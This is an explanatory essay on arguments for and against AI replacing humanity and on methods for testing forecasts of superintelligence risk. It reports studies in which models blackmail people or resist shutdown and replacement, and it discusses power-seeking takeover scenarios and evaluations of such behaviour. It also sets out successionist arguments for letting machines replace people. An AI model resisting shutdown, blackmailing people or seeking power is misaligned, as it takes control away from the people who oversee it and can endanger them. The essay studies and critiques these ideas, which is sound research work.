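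Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a talk in which he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have better experiences than ours, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He also thinks some kinds of succession should be avoided, a topic he discussed with the journalist Robert Wright in NonZero Newsletter (2026).

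His first condition would exclude Bostrom's sand-counting machine if it felt nothing, no matter how intelligent it was. But a conscious machine that kept gaining new powers could meet both conditions and still be cruel.

### Why kinship is not enough

Patel told Sutton that counting AI systems as part of humanity would not make them safe. The Nazis were human too, and if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing it power. Disliking the present does not justify every change, either. A Russian who wanted the tsar gone still had good reason to ask what would replace him.

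Patel agreed that parents should not plan their children's whole lives, but said they can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are values everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

Others doubt that AI systems are much like children. *Why I am not a successionist* compares our descent from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. They would succeed the chimpanzees without being descended from them. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarises an argument that powerful corporations, which often act with little concern for people in general, are a better comparison for AI systems than children are.

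### Consent

Sutton's charge of entitlement applies to someone who wants to control the whole future, but not to someone who objects to being killed, just as a family can refuse to leave its home without claiming to own the city.

Sutton says that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, because if most people refused and it happened anyway, it would not be voluntary. He also calls it aggressive to insist that the future must go one's own way, but a company that built a successor without asking the public would be doing that.

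Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mostly have to use force or trickery to get their way. Shiller's version avoids this problem by relying on people's choices. Kulveit also objects that nobody alive today has the right to decide this for everyone who might live later. Shiller could reply that people who never exist cannot be wronged, but his own argument gives weight to future people whose identities depend on our choices.

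Kulveit points out that successionists sometimes defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then treat this as support for whatever succession happens if nobody prevents it. Companies in competition would not necessarily build the happy and caring creatures Shiller describes.

### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

If the machines were not conscious, replacement would leave nobody to enjoy the better world. Shiller argues that if a machine behaves like us because of similar processes, we should think it has similar experiences, as we already do with other animals. But he accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know. Language models make the problem harder because they could describe feelings convincingly without having any.

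Faggella's *Martin Rees* is an interview with the British cosmologist, who sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. In the episode's title, whether we step aside depends on whether the machines are conscious.

The argument for replacement can hold even if the machines are probably not conscious. Suppose that the resources one person needs could support ten machines, each with a life twice as good as the person's if it is conscious and of no value otherwise. If the machines are conscious, their lives have 20 times the value of the person's. With a 10 per cent chance that they are, their expected value is twice the person's. Someone who cared only about expected well-being would therefore replace humanity, despite a 90 per cent chance that this would end all human experience for no benefit.

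Many people would take this as a reason to distrust such calculations. But even someone who trusts them should usually wait. If another century of research might settle the question, waiting would lose very little of a future lasting millions of years, whereas a mistaken replacement could be permanent.

### Williams and the human point of view

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Williams thought the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. Williams held that human beings matter more to us, and that this needs no justification from outside human life. Critics call such a preference speciesism, by analogy with racism. Williams replied that people who value rationality or consciousness instead also rely on what humans happen to care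 about.

He imagined aliens wiser than us who concluded that the universe would be better off without us. He thought people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a conqueror. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) cites a passage in which he says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

This directly challenges Sutton, who asks us to step back from being human and take the point of view of the universe. It is less effective against Shiller, because people already care about well-being. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of university notes, asks why critics of human privilege should need a cosmic viewpoint, since they can also judge from a human one. Grau concedes that Williams has no real argument against someone who values consciousness but not humanity as such.

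The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is morally arbitrary, because it depends only on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon, and thinks we would hardly mind. Grau answers that we would still regard them as human, because our everyday idea of a human being does not depend on a genetic code. This reply could help successionists, since a machine might also come to count as one of us, but only after sharing our lives, which is different from replacing us.

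People can also use loyalty to a group to excuse terrible things, as Williams recognised. But they can resist extinction out of loyalty to humanity without being cruel to machines, just as they can love their own children without harming anyone else's.

### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

Some successionists call machines a more refined form of life. "Refined" can mean more complex, more capable or morally better, but a more complex or capable being is not necessarily morally better. Faggella has written of a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents", but few people think a brilliant person is entitled to replace a less clever neighbour.

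Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. One argument for it comes from Hume, who held that reason helps us get what we want but cannot by itself make us want anything. For example, a traditional chess program has one part that searches through possible moves and another that scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will select moves for losing as skilfully as it selected them for winning.

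Intelligence and goals are harder to separate in a language model, which learns both from the same text. But emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly hostile, suggests that the model's values can change without a matching change in ability. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so we can't infer from it which ones developers are likely to build.

Other philosophers expect intelligent minds to converge on similar moral views. Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because once people start justifying their actions to others, they struggle to explain why only their own tribe should count. The abolition of slavery fits this account. If there are moral truths, better thinkers might also discover them, as mathematicians in different countries discover the same theorems.

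But a machine could know what is right and not care. Of the 15 officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, eight held doctorates. Moral progress has also depended on more than reasoning. Enslaved people, for example, rebelled and campaigned for their own freedom. A superintelligence might never have to justify itself to anyone who could resist it.

Moral convergence, if it happened, would weaken the case for a forced succession, because a machine with much better values than ours would presumably not kill people who wanted to live. It might persuade us to have fewer children, or conclude that we should stay. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) questions the related argument that people should use technology to become posthuman because posthumans would be better off. Advocates of either change have to show that the new state would be better.

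### Who holds these views, and why they spread

Faggella gave his talk about the flame of consciousness at an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. Vox reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Their attendance does not show that they agreed with Faggella, but he told a former congressman, who wanted AI to remain a tool, that most people in the room disagreed with that view.

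A researcher at a major AI company told a Vox reporter that he could accept human extinction because AI has learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on. Libraries also preserve human text, but their survival would be little comfort if humans went extinct.

Sutton and Verdon have defended succession under their own names. According to Vox, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds. Vox also says that the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan have expressed support for e/acc, and that Sam Altman has joked with Verdon online. Such support and jokes are much weaker evidence that these three want machines to replace people.

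Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on a Wall Street Journal essay about the "cheerful apocalyptics" of the technology industry. The headline goes too far, because Landymore mostly describes people who would accept extinction rather than hope for it. Even a small group could still matter. Qureshi summarises an interview whose guest worries that very few people can build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs could affect everyone.

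Kulveit attributes the spread of successionism to cultural evolution, in which people copy and modify ideas and some versions catch on. AI developers want to see themselves as good people, but many know the arguments that their work could end in disaster. Others feel sad that machines may make them obsolete, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves these tensions by presenting developers as heroes and the outcome as good. Kulveit adds that AI systems may spread softer versions of it, for example by telling users about a partnership between humans and AI.

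The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements to support it. He predicts that the tension is strongest among people close to AI development, so surveys could check whether successionism is more common among them. If they found that it is, the reason might be that people who already liked the idea of machine successors are more likely to work on AI. Kulveit acknowledges that his explanation doesn't settle whether successionism is true, though he believes it is false and dangerous. Comforting ideas spread on the other side too, such as the idea that machines will never match us.

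### What the public thinks

Pollsters more often ask people what they expect from AI than whether they would welcome a successor. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports on a Yahoo and YouGov survey. PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study in which extreme pessimism was not the norm and participants disagreed about whether AI should have moral rights. Neither result shows how many people would approve of being replaced.

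Questions about conscious AI are more relevant. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), the most common view is that future AI could be conscious and would then deserve some moral consideration, though not equal treatment with humans. It is unclear how much people would give up for AI welfare. Faggella's worthy successor would be both sentient and smarter than humans. In a 2023 survey of American adults by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI and 63 per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans.

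## How forecasts and risk estimates about superintelligence are tested

Nobody can yet check directly whether a superintelligence will arrive or what it would do. Researchers instead compare old forecasts with what happened, split large claims into steps, ask experts for probabilities, and name observations that would count against a claim. Opinion polls can't settle either question because they record what people want from AI.

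A forecast is easiest to score if it states a probability and a date. For yes-or-no events, forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who gives rain a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. A lower average score over many days means the forecaster was more accurate.

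Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to do the scoring, and if it survives, we learn very little about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. If humanity is still alive ten years later, the first person gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second gave it 99.9 per cent, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.11. To tell who is the better forecaster, we need forecasts about things that happen sooner or more often.

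### A billion artificial neurons by 2001

De Garis expects a war over artilects later this century, but the deadline for another of his forecasts has already passed. In 1993, at the ATR research laboratories in Japan, he set out to build an artificial brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001.

De Garis used simulated evolution. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes how a computer started with 30 to 100 small neural networks, tested how well each did a chosen job, and bred new networks from the best ones for several hundred generations. Engineers would then connect thousands of the winning networks, or modules, into a brain. Evolving one module took up to 69 minutes on an older machine, so the group designed special hardware to do it in about a second.

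In *ATR's BILLION NEURON ARTIFICIAL BRAIN PROJECT*, the abstract of a talk from the project's earlier years, de Garis reported circuits with 10 million neurons and expected to reach the billion-neuron target on time. By December 1998, his group expected at most 40 million in 1999, but wrote that the billion was "still reachable if we really want". In *An artificial brain*, de Garis and Korkin (2001) planned a brain of 75 million neurons to control a robot kitten. ATR closed the laboratory that February, and the project's last paper, in 2002, still gave 75 million. This figure is 7.5 per cent of the target, and it is the number of neurons the hardware could update, not the size of a working brain.

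De Garis's forecast for a project he ran himself was off by a factor of 13 over only eight years, which is a good reason to trust his forecasts for the rest of the century less. His error doesn't show that artilects are impossible. The Fudan University team later simulated far more neurons than he had wanted, although the result was not intelligent.

The forecaster could have used the phrase "if we really want" to excuse almost any result. A forecaster who adds such a condition should say beforehand how much money and effort would satisfy it.

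### The record of AI predictions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950, because a single failed forecast could be bad luck. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern as those still open, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

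People in different decades kept predicting that AI was about twenty years away. If they had been following evidence toward a real date, the expected wait should have shrunk as that date approached. A twenty-year forecast is near enough to interest an audience, and few people will remember to check it when the time comes. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

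They attributed the poor record partly to a lack of feedback. Experts usually develop good judgement when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody gets such feedback on the arrival of human-level AI, because it has not happened yet. The collection of predictions is also biased, since people with dramatic predictions are more likely to publish them. It gives a strong reason to distrust confident dates, but doesn't show whether human-level AI will arrive earlier or later than people think.

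### Forecasts that proved too slow

Recent forecasts of AI's performance on tests have mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including Todd's own, with the past 18 months of results. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He says he underestimated progress partly because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

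In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. An OpenAI model seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, although mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts who answered in 2025 gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

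Todd finds that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks 11 prominent forecasts and had settled five of them by September 2026. Only one had come true, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

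Five cases prove little, especially since the site deliberately picks the most prominent claims. But the two records may be consistent, because people have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would do well on tests and, in these prominent cases, to overestimate how quickly it would replace workers. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the second International AI Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Forecasters who underestimated progress on FrontierMath might therefore still expect superintelligence too soon.

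### Splitting a claim into steps

Another method is to break an argument into premises and estimate each one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the risk that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks (65 per cent).
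2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
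6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the future's value (95 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022, Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

Dividing the estimate into steps makes it easier to see which disagreements matter. Raising the third premise from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the total, while raising the sixth to certainty hardly changes it. The steps also separate the chance that people build such machines from what happens afterwards. If we assume the first two premises, Carlsmith's original figures imply a risk of about 10 per cent. This figure is more relevant to the eradication claim, though his premises don't require a human-like machine or anyone's death.

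The conclusion of a long argument can be less likely than it seems. If each of six steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 74 per cent. Someone who finds every step plausible could therefore judge the conclusion either unlikely or likely, depending on whether they take "plausible" to mean 80 or 95 per cent.

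#### When the steps are connected

Yudkowsky and Soares think this method often makes disasters look too unlikely. Multiplying six probabilities gives the right answer only if each is estimated as if all the earlier steps had already happened, which people find hard to imagine.

Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that powerful AI is hard to control and a 25 per cent chance that it is easy to control. Each of the six steps has a 95 per cent chance of happening if it is hard and a 35 per cent chance if it is easy. Averaged over both cases, each step has an 80 per cent chance. But the chance that all six happen is about 55 per cent, more than twice the 26 per cent we get by treating them as unrelated. After five steps have happened, we should be almost sure that AI is hard to control, and should give the sixth a chance of about 95 per cent.

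Several routes can also lead to the same outcome. If there were three unrelated routes to human extinction, each with a 26 per cent chance, the total chance of extinction would be about 60 per cent. The routes may share causes, which would make the total lower. Carlsmith's figure covers only AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, so it leaves out, for example, a dictator who uses an obedient AI to kill people.

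The same method can be used to estimate the chance of survival. Soares has argued that a good outcome needs many things to go right. If survival required six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, humanity would have only a 26 per cent chance. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether disaster or safety needs the long list of steps, and multiplying probabilities can't settle that. When outside reviewers assessed Carlsmith's argument, Soares put the risk above 77 per cent, while Thorstad put it far below 1 per cent.

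### What surveys of experts measure

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues, and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

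The respondents gave a median date of 2042 for a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the median was 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, which is back within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common. AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2098. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement, but the answers are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

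AI Impacts also asked how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was about 18 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. He points out that outsiders can usually trust a consensus among experts, but that there is none on this question.

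The question combines two very different outcomes, so someone who expects machines to rule over eight billion comfortable people could answer 50 per cent while thinking extinction almost impossible. It also covers AI of any kind, so the result is not an estimate of whether a human-like superintelligence would eradicate humanity. The result also doesn't measure how much researchers worry about the danger. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

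Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to an earlier round partly because asking about extinction can make the idea seem more credible. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some evidence that worried people did not dominate. But only about one in ten people invited to the latest survey replied. Portfolio says employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they publish less.

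Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard event about AI risk. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and the survey also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' agreement with the median human answer in the latest survey adds little evidence, because their answers are not independent. The models learned from much of the same writing, which probably included articles about earlier surveys.

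Few surveys ask about superintelligence itself. One that did, from 2012 and 2013, had 170 respondents. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that the median respondent gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by the 2040s, and a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Respondents gave about a one in three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

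#### Why quoted probabilities are hard to compare

Individual researchers often give much higher figures than the surveys. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The text of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives that period, but its summary says "this decade", which would end several years sooner. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

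If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would mean about 1 per cent a year, while 70 per cent over three years would mean about 33 per cent a year. Williams's figure, unlike Hubinger's, assumes that governments don't act, so he might give a much lower number if he expected them to.

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on what counts as catastrophic. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, could count as catastrophic.

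### Why experts and skilled forecasters disagree

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of whom specialised in AI. Participants exchanged arguments for months, and the institute offered rewards for persuading others. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

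Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust gradually. Humans have never gone extinct, so this method starts with a very low estimate of extinction risk. Experts tend to rely more on how the technology works. They know things that superforecasters may miss, but people who think AI is extremely dangerous or powerful are also more likely to make a career of studying it.

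Neither group has a track record of predicting human extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly by forecasting events months or a few years ahead. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-range forecasts, it found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Both had underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. The experts were closer, but this does not show whether they are also better at predicting extinction.

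The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for the source of the disagreement. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Both groups thought a very bad outcome from AI was quite possible within a thousand years, and much of their disagreement was about how fast things would happen. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer. One of the best was an independent finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected this to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

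Experts and superforecasters were much closer on dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their April and May forecasts for an AI that could outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

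The typical expert's 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2050 assumes that the system arrives before 2100. After accounting for the chance that it doesn't, the estimate appears to be roughly 40 per cent. Even then, the system might fall short of superintelligence, because it would only have to outperform nine in ten professionals, not greatly exceed everyone.

In another 2026 study, however, 38 superforecasters expected slower AI progress to 2030 than 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy did, as Klement describes in *How fast is AI going to develop?*. But people within each group also disagreed widely, so knowing someone's group helps only a little in guessing their forecast.

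### Which observations would change the odds

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that they don't resemble religious ones. The claim that superhuman machine intelligence is an evolutionary necessity isn't falsifiable without a date, because every year without superintelligence is consistent with it. Sutton's estimate of a 50% chance of something like artificial general intelligence by 2040 is easier to test, although if it didn't arrive by then, that would be only weak evidence against him.

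Other forecasts cover a much shorter period. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. He will have been wrong if people still do most of the essential work of AI research at the end of that year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a deadly disaster or an overthrown government within six months, but he gives no numerical probability, so nobody can score the forecast.

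Researchers can test parts of the claim that a superintelligent AI would eradicate humanity without waiting to see whether it does. Some people fear, for example, that an AI could design a virus and trick someone into making it. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also trained in microbiology, told Scripps News that such work depends on getting the order, temperature and other conditions right, and would probably fail. Researchers could measure whether AI helps people complete harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. If it does, this route to extinction would be more plausible, but an attacker would still have to spread the virus and find the survivors.

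An observation is useful only if we would expect it more under one explanation than another. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a lasting wish to survive. If a model with that wish would blackmail someone in 90 per cent of tests, and a model that merely imitates fiction would do so in 60 per cent, seeing blackmail raises our estimate only to about 14 per cent. Now suppose we tell the model that we are shutting it down to replace it with a better one. If a model with the wish would resist 80 per cent of the time and a model without it only 5 per cent, seeing it comply lowers our estimate from 10 to about 2 per cent. The second test is much more informative because the two kinds of model would behave more differently in it.

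The following observations would help to test the two claims:

| Observation | Effect on confidence | Measured today? |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs and trains a better successor without human help | Raises the necessity claim | Partly, by METR at Anthropic |
| AI keeps improving after spending on it stops growing | Raises the necessity claim | No, because spending is still growing |
| AI stops improving although spending keeps growing | Lowers the necessity claim | Yes, but mainly on tasks with clear answers |
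| Countries agree on limits and keep to them for decades | Lowers the necessity claim | No, because there is no such agreement |
| Many old, Earth-like planets show signs of technology | Raises the premise that evolution favours intelligence | Astronomers have barely begun to look |
| Models resist replacement even when it would serve their task | Raises the eradication claim | Yes, in a few small tests |
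| AI systems harm people out of hostility when it gains them nothing else | Raises the eradication claim | Partly, in studies of incidents |
| More human-like machines of equal ability attack weaker rivals more often | Raises the eradication claim | No |
| Human-like machines with real power and no supervision still protect people | Lowers the eradication claim | No, only in simulated situations |

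Some existing measurements are hard to check. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can be an independent check on Anthropic while relying on the company for access. A law giving outside investigators access to company data and the right to publish it would make the first observation in the table much easier to test.

The largest gap is that the blackmail and shutdown tests can't show whether human likeness makes machines more dangerous, because every model in them learned from human writing. A better experiment would compare systems of similar ability, some that learned mainly from people and others that learned mainly by trial and error in artificial worlds. Researchers would put both kinds in simulated conflicts where they could gain by eliminating a weaker group, and in others where they could gain just as much by leaving it alone. The eradication claim would become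 more credible if the human-like systems attacked more often, especially when attacking brought them no advantage. If both kinds attacked equally often, the danger would seem to come from pursuing goals rather than from resembling us.
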